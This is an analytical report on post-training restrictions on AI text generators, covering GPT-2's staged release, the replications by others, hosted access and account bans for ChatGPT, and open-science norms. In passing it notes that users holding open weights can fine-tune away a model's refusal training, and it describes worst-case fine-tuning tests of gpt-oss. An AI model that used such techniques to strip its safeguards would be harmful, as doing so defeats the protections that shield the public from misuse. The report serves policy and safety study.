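# Restricting AI text generators after they are built: effects on misuse and on open science

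## Measures after a model is built, and the norms of open science

An AI text generator is a language model that takes a user's instruction or opening line and writes text such as a news report, a product review, a letter to the council or a piece of software. The result is often fluent enough to pass for a person's work. Text generators are a dual-use technology, meaning that they can serve good ends and seriously harmful ones. For example, a model that can draft a patent claim can also draft a false invoice. Once a model exists, its maker can still decide who gets it and on what terms, and other people (website owners, legislators, readers) can limit how widely its output spreads. Developers have tried many such restrictions since 2019. A restriction may hinder misuse, but it may also keep the model from scientists who want to examine it, repeat the work or build on it.

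### Weights and hosted access

A text generator consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. In training, the developer has the model predict each next word in huge quantities of text and adjusts the weights slightly after every error. Everything the finished model can do depends on these weights, which are stored as a file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who has the file can copy it, post it or leak it.

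With hosted access, the model's weights stay on the maker's servers. Users send text through a website or a programming interface (API) and get text back, so the maker can watch requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. With open weights, anyone may download the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five things that then change: more people have access, they can customise the model more freely, they can run it on their own machines without showing anyone their data, the maker cannot recall copies, and the maker by default cannot see what people do with them. Customising probably matters most for misuse. Makers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a user with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the user chooses.

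The contrast between hosted and open-weight models is a little less sharp than this suggests. Some makers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which creates a similar weakness. Companies that rent out computers for running open-weight models know which models they serve, and could help a developer look for abuse. Cost also limits who can run an open-weight model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that is available from one that people can actually use. It puts the hardware for running Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, even in compressed form, whereas a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 would run on a personal computer. The small model may be enough for many kinds of propaganda. There is still little dispute that open weights make misuse harder to prevent and to trace. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found this, according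 to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

### The misuses at issue

Fabricated news was the first misuse to worry people. In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence used their model Grover to write articles about a supposed link between vaccines and autism. On average, readers trusted these articles more than propaganda written by people.

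Astroturfing, or faking grassroots comments, misleads officials and the public about what ordinary people think. A Los Angeles Times investigation, which GovTech reprinted, traced more than 20,000 comments against a Southern California air-quality proposal to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The regulator dropped the proposal. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reported that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in that campaign, so the case illustrates the concern about AI astroturfing but does not prove it.

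Text generators can also be used to write fake reviews. A seller could generate two hundred five-star reviews of one kettle, each in a different voice. A fraudster could generate an email that greets an accounts clerk by name, mentions a real supplier and asks for a payment to a new bank account. Generated text, images and audio increasingly appear in scams and extortion, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the same safety report.

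People did all of these things by hand before text generators existed. The generators lower the cost and increase the volume. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a study of how propagandists might use them, points out that influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to sway public opinion, can succeed without AI.

### From the laboratory to the reader

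The ethicist Julian Koplin, drawing on older debates about dangerous biology, describes a pipeline from research through dissemination to use. Harm occurs only if someone makes a discovery, the discovery or technology reaches people with bad intentions, and those people use it effectively. At the research stage, researchers, funders and ethics committees can decide against a risky project. Decisions about publishing and releasing come next. At the final stage, the task is to limit the damage. Koplin says fake news does less harm among readers who can recognise a reputable source, just as a deliberate release of polio would kill fewer people in a well-vaccinated population.

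Koplin uses "downstream" mainly for that last group of steps. In this report, a downstream measure is anything that anyone does against misuse after the model is built, including decisions about release. Training is a natural dividing line because, once it is finished, nobody can choose not to build the model.

The 2023 study of influence operations describes a similar chain with four links: model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. Its "dissemination" refers to the spread of the text, while Koplin's refers to the spread of the technology. The extra link is useful because a propagandist with an excellent model still needs accounts, websites and an audience, and a platform can intervene at that point whether or not it knows which model wrote the posts.

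*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual framework for classifying the steps a maker controls. It sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The measures taken after a model is built can be matched to these levels.

- **Withholding** is the fully closed end. Google DeepMind's Gopher began there. Outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show, which may be the flattering examples.
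- **Staging** means publishing smaller versions first and larger ones later, while watching for misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It fails if the file gets out early. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker first offered hosted access.
- **Hosting** covers two levels. A website lets people type and read. An API lets them send queries from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune, while the maker still tracks and limits what they do.
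- **Gating** means that the maker chooses the users. It has no level of its own, since a maker can gate a website, an API or a download. Approved users of a download can pass the file on, so Solaiman calls gating unreliable there, though still a barrier.
- **Licensing** lets people have the weights but forbids listed uses. Enforcement is hard, and malicious users can simply ignore the terms.
- **Marking** puts a watermark into the text during generation, a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can find.
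- **Action where the text arrives** needs no help from the maker. Platforms can remove accounts, legislators can penalise deception, and readers can learn to check sources.

Full openness is the level beyond download, where the training data and everything else are also public. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, released its GPT-J model this way.

Staging fits awkwardly in the gradient because it concerns time, while the neighbouring levels concern the kind of access. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, avoid this by asking separately what a developer releases, when, and to whom. Under this scheme, two downloadable models can still differ a great deal, for example if one developer gives the weights to everybody at once and the other gives them to approved universities after a year.

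### What scientists owe one another

The classic statement of scientific openness is *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), a sociologist's description of how scientists expect each other to behave. It names four norms: universalism, "communism", disinterestedness and organized skepticism. By communism, Merton means that findings belong to the scientific community because they come from collaboration, including with earlier scientists. The discoverer keeps a claim to recognition and very little else. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who failed to communicate important discoveries. Colleagues could admire his talent and modesty and still think his silence wrong, even though he had no ulterior motive.

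The other norms give this one a practical purpose. Scientists are supposed to doubt claims until the evidence is available, and Merton says fraud is rare in science largely because fellow experts can check results. They can check a result only if they have access to what they need to do so.

It is unclear whether Merton's norm of common ownership extends to model weights. He wrote about substantive findings, and saw an unresolved conflict between common ownership of science and the treatment of technology as private property. A text generator is both science and technology, so a company that withholds the weights can say that it has published its finding and kept only its technology private. One could reply that nobody can fully check a finding about how a model behaves without the weights. This seems right for many AI papers, but it supports access for people checking the findings more clearly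 than it supports access for everyone.

In its Recommendation on Open Science, adopted in November 2021, UNESCO's General Conference called for open publications, research data, software and source code, among other things. The Recommendation does not list model weights, but they would fall within its scope if they count as data, as they do in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for ranking how open a model is.

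The Recommendation says that access should be "as open as possible" and that any restriction must be proportionate and justified. It then gives a closed list of grounds:

- human rights, national security, legal process and public order;
- confidentiality, privacy, personal information and respect for human subjects;
- intellectual property;
- sacred and secret indigenous knowledge;
- rare, threatened or endangered species.

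UNESCO's Recommendation does not list misuse itself as a reason for restricting access. A developer worried about propaganda would have to appeal to national security, public order or human rights, and show that the restriction was proportionate. A developer who wanted to protect a product could cite intellectual property, which seems easier to argue. The Recommendation also permits sharing with specific users, which resembles gated release, but it expects local, national or regional governing bodies to set the criteria. It accepts that the need for a restriction may change over time, which is consistent with staged release. However, its advice is addressed to states, and a company can disregard it.

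AI researchers also disagree about how open their work should be. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, says that AI research should stay open to all, but also that prudence calls for restricting access where dangerous misuse is likely. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote both passages. They add that the field was never as open in practice as its ideals, because few laboratories publish enough detail for straightforward replication, often withholding it for commercial reasons or convenience. Koplin denies that openness must always come first.

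### Paper, code, data, weights

An AI developer can open some parts of its work and keep others back, and each part is good for different research.

A paper describing a model lets other researchers follow the reasoning behind it and, if they can afford it, try to build something similar. With the code, they don't have to guess at the steps, but code that depends on a company's internal libraries mostly won't run outside the company. With the training data, they can trace a bias in the output back to its source. They can also check whether a test's questions were already in the training text, since a high score means little if they were.

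Access to a model's weights lets researchers experiment on the model itself. They have used weights to work out which internal components produce a behaviour, to develop watermarks, and to show how little fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's safety training. Weights also stay the same, whereas makers of hosted models regularly retire them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Safety filters can also hinder research. Park and colleagues needed a model without them for their 2022 work simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech.

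A model with open weights may still be closed in ways that matter to science. *The Model Openness Framework* objects to calling such models "open source" and lists 17 items that a complete release could contain. The Open Source Initiative, which certifies software licences, based its proposed definition of open-source AI on 11 of those items, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

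### Two questions for every restriction

The first question is how much the measure reduced malicious use compared with what would have happened without it. Counting closed accounts does not answer this, because their owners may have gone back to writing by hand, or moved to another model, which is known as displacement. Displacement is easier when good alternatives exist, and open-weight models now lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

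Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that an open release adds to the risk society already faces. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open release increases the risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Of the seven studies they checked against these steps, six were incomplete. The study on disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that writing was the main expense, and Kapoor and colleagues think that distribution probably costs more. They concluded only that these studies had not established an increase in risk, not that the risk was low, and they were judging the much weaker models of early 2024.

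A restriction can also be useful if it only delays misuse. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, describe an "access ratchet", in which a technology that has become easy to get and proved useful to malicious users generally cannot be withdrawn. They also recognise the "defector problem", in which another group may release what more cautious groups hold back. Even then, slowing access might give defenders time to prepare, much as security researchers keep a software flaw private until the vendor has fixed it. A delay of a few months could therefore count as a success if someone used it to prepare defences.

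The second question is who lost the ability to inspect, reproduce or modify the model. This is a separate question because the marginal-risk framework, by its own description, offers no way to weigh risks against benefits. The loss again depends on what each group could have done without the restriction. A university group without $200,000 for hardware loses little when a giant model's weights stay private, while a group that studies the internals of small models may lose its whole subject if those weights are withheld too. A political scientist who counts slanted answers can use an API as long as the developer doesn't change the model, but a team adapting a model to a neglected language needs to be able to modify it. Solaiman adds that the large developers are mostly in Western countries while people use their systems everywhere, so the people affected often lack access.

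### Measuring how far an influence operation gets

The effects of influence operations are harder to measure than those of fraud, where one can at least try to count the money lost, because nobody can easily observe whether an operation changed anyone's mind. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed a six-category scale that instead measures whether the material spreads beyond the community and platform where the operators planted it.

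| Category | How far the operation gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017: 15,000 tweets in minutes, none a couple of hours later |
| 2 | Spread between communities on one platform, or several platforms with no such spread | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network on three platforms whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
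| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to new communities | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the material | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar and the World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 hack and leak of Democratic National Committee emails, after which senior staff resigned |

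A category describes an operation at one moment. Russia's Internet Research Agency had little organic spread in 2014, reached Category 6 in 2016, and by October 2019 was back to one platform with limited reach.

A high category does not mean that the operation worked. In May 2016 the same agency, from St. Petersburg, organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told people to bring guns to one of them. This operation counts as Category 6, but fewer than a dozen protesters came, along with perhaps 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo points out that an observer who doesn't know what the operators wanted cannot say whether they got it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* reports that the scale suits operations that need to go viral and works less well for others. The scale was not meant for reviews or for fraud, in which an email to a single pensioner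 can do all its damage without being forwarded.

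## GPT-2: releasing a model in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version had 1.5 billion weights, compared with 117 million in OpenAI's previous model, and could continue a short opening for several paragraphs. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a report that included a biologist named Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It often took several tries to get text this coherent.

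OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model. The company published a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. It was worried about misleading news articles and fake or abusive posts on social media. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

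Shevlane reconstructed the episode in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, drawing on 42 interviews with people in AI research held between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI told him that people had urged the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The same interviewee remembered sitting in an airport that winter, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and realising how good the model had become.

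OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages partly because it feared misuse. Its staff also expected later models to be more dangerous, and they wanted the field to start practising caution while the stakes were low. They felt some urgency because a Google blog post in January 2019 had listed realistic, long articles among the exciting applications of a related model, and OpenAI wanted to frame the issue before somebody else released such a model in the usual way. The decision is hard to judge because it could have given the field useful practice even if it prevented no misuse.

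### Four sizes in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published a second model.

| Date (2019) | Weights in the newly released model | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from the larger models and a first detector |
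| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the process and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse of the models it had already released. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, describes how staff monitored public online forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by the May release. The participants showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought press coverage had attracted them and saw no sign that they had the means to carry out a serious attack. The report also acknowledges that governments and other well-resourced groups are much harder to monitor.

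OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger models under contract. Cornell University studied whether readers believe generated text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. The contracts prohibited commercial use, work beyond the agreed project and sharing the model with anyone else. In August OpenAI said a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release the last model.

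### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell ran the first survey, which they published in Foreign Affairs. They showed each of 500 respondents one article, either an original from the New York Times or one generated by GPT-2. Depending on the article, 58 to 72% of readers found the synthetic text credible, compared with 83% for the original. OpenAI said this result and Grover's success at generating propaganda made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

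A person picked out the better samples to imitate how a real disinformation team would work, so the survey measured GPT-2 together with an editor. That seems the right choice for studying propaganda, but the results provide little evidence about what the model could do unattended and in bulk. Each respondent read only one article, so each percentage is based on a fraction of the 500 respondents. Readers may also find an article credible without changing their minds because of it.

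A later Cornell survey compared the model sizes, which was more relevant to OpenAI's decision. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said that the small difference between the two larger models made it more inclined to release the full one. This was an argument about marginal risk, made five years before Kapoor and colleagues set out their framework for assessing it.

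Based on the same scores, the August release seems more consequential than the final one. Moving from 355 to 774 million weights raised credibility by 0.65 points, more than three times the gain from the final step. OpenAI published the comparison only in November, when the 774-million model had been public for over two months. Staging was a useful way to learn about the next release, but the most important figure, the 0.65-point gain, was published one release late.

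To test how extremists could misuse GPT-2, researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist writing. The resulting models could generate synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that a group with the weights could adapt a general model to its own cause, but not that any such group wanted to, or that machine-written propaganda would recruit more people than what extremists already wrote by hand.

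### Why OpenAI released the full model

By November OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated groups could build such models without its help. Although other organisations had by then released larger models, OpenAI said it was keeping to its original plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release to learn from. The senior staff member whom Shevlane interviewed conceded that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

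The absence of observed misuse was a reasonable ground for going ahead, but it also weakens the case that the delay prevented much harm. If nobody did anything noticeable with the 774-million model, it is hard to believe that many people were waiting to do damage with a model that readers found 0.19 points more credible. The delay can still be defended as a precaution, since OpenAI did not know in February what would happen when it released the smaller models, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. How serious the delay's drawbacks were, and whether it could have prevented harm, depends on how easily others could rebuild the model.

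### Rebuilding the model

Other groups could rebuild GPT-2 quite easily. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had done so. The method was mostly familiar, the training text came from the public web, and Shevlane estimates that the computing for one training run cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

The first public challenge came in late May from the team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that built Grover, a model of the same type trained on news. They had started only in April. Like OpenAI, they published the smaller models and held back the largest, but they also published their training code and sent the largest model to researchers who asked for it by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he vetted applicants by searching for their names on Google, and that an educational email address helped. He was not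 very worried about misuse because he thought Grover's detectors were an adequate defence. He held back the largest model mainly to avoid upsetting colleagues who thought it was dangerous. His team released it to everyone in September, when similar models were already public.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it during a university vacation and had never worked with this kind of model before. Google gave him free computing time, which he valued at around $43,000. In his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complained bitterly about Google's documentation and error messages, so for a determined student the tools seem to have been at least as much of an obstacle as the science.

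OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, spoke to Leahy within a day and explained the possible misuses in more detail than the company had published, with examples from Russian disinformation about Crimea. Leahy accepted the argument but still leaned towards release. Then he talked to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI. The researcher thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he was concerned about far more powerful systems, whose makers would need to feel free to take their time. He thought that if the field mocked or undercut the first laboratory that hesitated, later ones would learn to rush. Leahy changed his mind completely and kept the model private. His version turned out to be much weaker than he had thought, so withholding it did more to support a norm of caution than to protect the public.

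In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, and their colleagues released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2* so that others could build on it. They had adapted training code that the Grover team had put online. On standard tests their model generally performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. They had asked some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team before releasing the weights.

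For this replication, the students used about $500,000 of computing, which Google again supplied for free. However, they trained ten models, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have done it for under $10,000. Researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000. A government could easily afford even the highest of these figures, and a modest criminal business could afford the lowest.

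Google had a commercial reason to be generous. According to Gokaslan, GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's specialised chips, because for a time they were by far the easiest hardware to train such a model on. Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly, since it did not want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power. Its competitor NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model that summer and published the code but not the weights. OpenAI could ask fellow researchers to be patient, but it had no such influence over hardware companies.

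In September, Salesforce published the weights of CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the style of its output, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful to a propagandist. CTRL removed much of that difficulty two months before OpenAI's final GPT-2 release.

### Who lost time

Shevlane estimates that the staged release made malicious people wait about four to seven months longer before they could download something like the full GPT-2. He calls the episode a partial success. Whether the delay was useful depends on who was delayed and what others did in the meantime.

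Releasing GPT-2 in stages cannot have delayed a government for long. Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, conceded this in the fullest contemporary defence of OpenAI, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He wrote that those with most to gain from GPT-2 were large corporations and governments, which could easily pay for their own version, and he expected a copy to appear online within a few months anyway. That leaves people with bad intentions and few resources, the group OpenAI could observe best, on public forums. They did not seem able to do much even with the models they had. The direct reduction in misuse was therefore probably small, but this evidence comes from a company monitoring abuse of its own product, and competent spammers have no reason to reveal themselves on a forum.

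Zelikman thought the delay could still be valuable because it gave lawmakers a chance to respond. His main worry was astroturfing. Someone had filed masses of fake comments with the American telecommunications regulator in support of ending net neutrality, and they were detected because their wording was nearly identical. With GPT-2, the same person could produce any number of short comments that all differed. But the delay was short by legislative standards. OpenAI testified to Congress in June about synthetic media, and its partners produced the studies described above. It also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, which it considered too inaccurate to use alone. This work added to knowledge but fell short of a defence that a newspaper or regulator could have used by November. In April, a member of OpenAI's policy staff had warned a colleague that they were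 nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

Most researchers had to wait along with everyone else. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools available for detecting text from those same models. Zellers made a similar complaint. He and his colleagues had applied for access and were offered the use of a model through a demonstration page. They would not have had the largest model, any weights, or a way to change how the model selected its words, so they concluded that they could not do their research under those conditions and built Grover instead.

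Cohen and Zellers may have expected too much from access to models. Shevlane suggested to Zellers that giving the public a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests would not make the world safer. Zellers agreed, but replied that researchers should at least be allowed to study the guns. Studying a model does not necessarily reveal a better defense against it, however, and a detector helps only if websites are willing to run it and readers care about the result. A doctoral student at Berkeley also told Shevlane that open release lets the whole field find out whether a model can be misused, "and at that point, it's too late".

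OpenAI's staged release did not delay only honest researchers, and it gave them smaller models to use in the meantime: a small one from the first day, a medium one from May, and one about half the size of the full model from August. Someone probing for gender bias or testing a training method could do much of their work with these. The delay mainly hurt people who needed the largest model in particular, such as those studying which abilities appear with size, and people who needed a common standard for comparing their own large models. Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to provide such a standard.

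Restricting researchers' access seems to have shortened the delay as well. The Grover team and the Brown students both wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own versions when they could not. The Grover team's code then helped the Brown students publish a full-sized model. Shevlane concludes that a better way of giving researchers access would have made the staged release stronger. OpenAI did not trust academic laboratories to keep the weights safe, and in 2019 it had no convenient way to let hundreds of outsiders use a model without sending them the weights. A year later, it solved much of this problem by hosting GPT-3.

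### The dispute over norms

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made an early case for release but did not say that OpenAI was wrong. Later that month the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published a sharper criticism, mostly of how OpenAI had made its decision. EFF objected that the company had offered a short list of dangers without anything like a rigorous risk assessment, and had let a few journalists use the full model before other scientists could. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed, and nobody outside the company could check whether they were justified by what the model could do.

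EFF worried more about what other companies would do next. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and the expectation of openness was one of the few pressures on them to share. If a respected laboratory could withhold a model by citing society's interest, others with less sincere motives could do the same. EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

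It also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from the way security researchers handle software flaws. With fake news there is no vendor to notify and no fix to wait for, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication. OpenAI addressed the last objection by announcing further stages in May and releasing the full model in November. The other two still apply, and Shevlane and Dafoe later developed the comparison with security at greater length.

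Many researchers doubted that GPT-2 was new enough to justify special treatment. One joked on Twitter that its score for predicting Wikipedia text was 0.8 better than the previous best, "So it's dangerous now." That score was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and it had improved only slightly, from 18.3 to 17.48. Zelikman pointed instead to LAMBADA, a test in which the right word depends on a long preceding passage. Perplexity there fell from 99 to 8.6. This seems the more relevant figure, because a fake article has to stay coherent over a long passage. The critics were still right that the improvement came mainly from more data and computing, which others could buy.

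The best argument for OpenAI's staged release is that it could set a precedent for handling riskier research, even if GPT-2 itself was not dangerous. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create the first. Zelikman likewise valued a low-stakes case that made people debate the question before a serious one arose. Some sceptics accepted this argument. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staging achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded OpenAI's intention but questioned the publicity around the release.

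Shevlane's interviews suggest that OpenAI's precedent influenced other companies. The start-up Hugging Face held back its large model until OpenAI had released its own. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same out of respect for its colleagues, though it said it considered the fake-news risk overstated. In early 2020 Google kept the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot private, and Microsoft did the same with a 17-billion-parameter model. The OpenAI staff member attributed such decisions largely to journalists, who had begun asking awkward questions about new models. Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind several of these decisions, so their reasons remain uncertain. A company with a product to protect might have kept its weights private anyway.

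He found that companies could follow the new practice more readily than universities. A company can require internal review before publication, and it employs lawyers and policy staff who notice problems. Over half of the papers at a major AI conference come from universities alone, where researchers have careers to build and nobody has much power to stop a colleague from publishing. Several academics he interviewed said it was not their job to hold work back. They saw models as knowledge, left misuse to governments, or assumed that someone else would publish if they did not. When Salesforce's researchers released CTRL, they similarly argued that users shape what a model becomes, and they cited an estimate that fine-tuning one such model for a new task cost about $3. An OpenAI interviewee drew the opposite conclusion from the gap between training and fine-tuning costs, arguing that a laboratory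 that has spent heavily on training gives up its only influence over a model when it uploads the weights.

The decisions at Google and Microsoft fit both the drift towards closed research that EFF had predicted and the habit of caution that OpenAI had hoped for. Either way, outside researchers increasingly needed a company's permission to examine the largest models of 2020.

### OpenAI returns to open weights

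OpenAI did not release another language model with open weights until 5 August 2025, when it published gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. It released both at once rather than in stages, under a permissive licence, after trying to find out what the worst users could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and on hacking challenges. The altered model still performed worse in both fields than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

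These worst-case tests did not cover propaganda. In April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing severe risks. It said it would handle persuasion by restricting political campaigning in its terms of use and investigating misuse of its products. Those methods suit a hosted model but do little against someone running gpt-oss on their own computer.

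In 2019, before releasing the full GPT-2 model, which was far weaker than gpt-oss, OpenAI let outside researchers fine-tune it on extremist writing and measure how many readers believed its articles. OpenAI published no comparable study for gpt-oss. It could have argued that gpt-oss added little to this risk because propagandists could already download other capable models, and that may well be true.

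## ChatGPT: hosting the model and banning abusers

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never offered the weights for download. From June it let outsiders use the model through an API, at first only people it picked from a waiting list. Developers who built a product on GPT-3 had to submit it for review before launch, and OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. OpenAI hosted the model partly so that it could tighten or loosen access as it learned what people did with it.

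The waiting list lasted until November 2021, but people on it had an alternative from June 2021, when EleutherAI published GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size and well below the full model, but it was good enough to write short messages. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the political board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse, and had bots post thousands of the model's messages there. OpenAI could have closed the account of a customer who did this with GPT-3, but EleutherAI could not do the same because using GPT-J did not require an account.

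People whom OpenAI's vetting kept away from its best model could still get a usable one. The company soon gave up most of the vetting. When it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone in a supported country could sign up within minutes, and OpenAI came to rely on noticing misuse once people were using the model.

### From sign-up to ban

A hosting company first decides where to offer its service. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, which probably deters casual users there but not professionals. In all five operations described in OpenAI's June, August and October 2026 reports, the operators connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location.

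Users must also accept rules, which in OpenAI's case forbid covert influence operations and political campaigning. A propagandist will agree to any terms, so the rules matter mainly because they give the company grounds to close an account.

The model can then refuse particular requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its June report on two groups of accounts from China, gives examples. One group asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, and ChatGPT refused. The other asked ChatGPT to design a system that would scrape posts by "key persons" and send warnings about them. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it.

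However, the first group also asked ChatGPT for comments complaining that data centres push up household electricity bills, and it wrote them. Many Americans sincerely hold this view, and the group posted its comments next to links to real news stories. The comments were deceptive because the operators were in China and pretended to be Americans from various backgrounds. Refusals work badly against this kind of misuse because an American angry about electricity bills could make the same request. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a "gray zone" of such requests that are hard to judge by themselves.

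For this reason, companies also watch what an account does over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, does this. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check users' requests and the model's answers before or after delivery. Other tools summarise large volumes of conversations so staff can look for patterns of misuse.

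OpenAI's investigators try to find out who is behind a suspicious account and where its output goes by searching social media for the generated text and studying what else the user has entered. The group that complained about electricity prices had uploaded a work report explaining how to build credible Facebook accounts, keep backups and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded from such material that the operators probably worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments in China as clients.

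The company bans the accounts at the end of an investigation. It may also share its findings with the authorities and other companies, and publish some of them. The banned operators can still open new accounts or switch to a model with open weights.

### The threat reports up to summer 2026

OpenAI first reported on influence operations in May 2024. It had banned accounts belonging to five of them, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), the operations mainly generated text such as posts and comments, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China* (2024) adds that they wrote comments in several languages.

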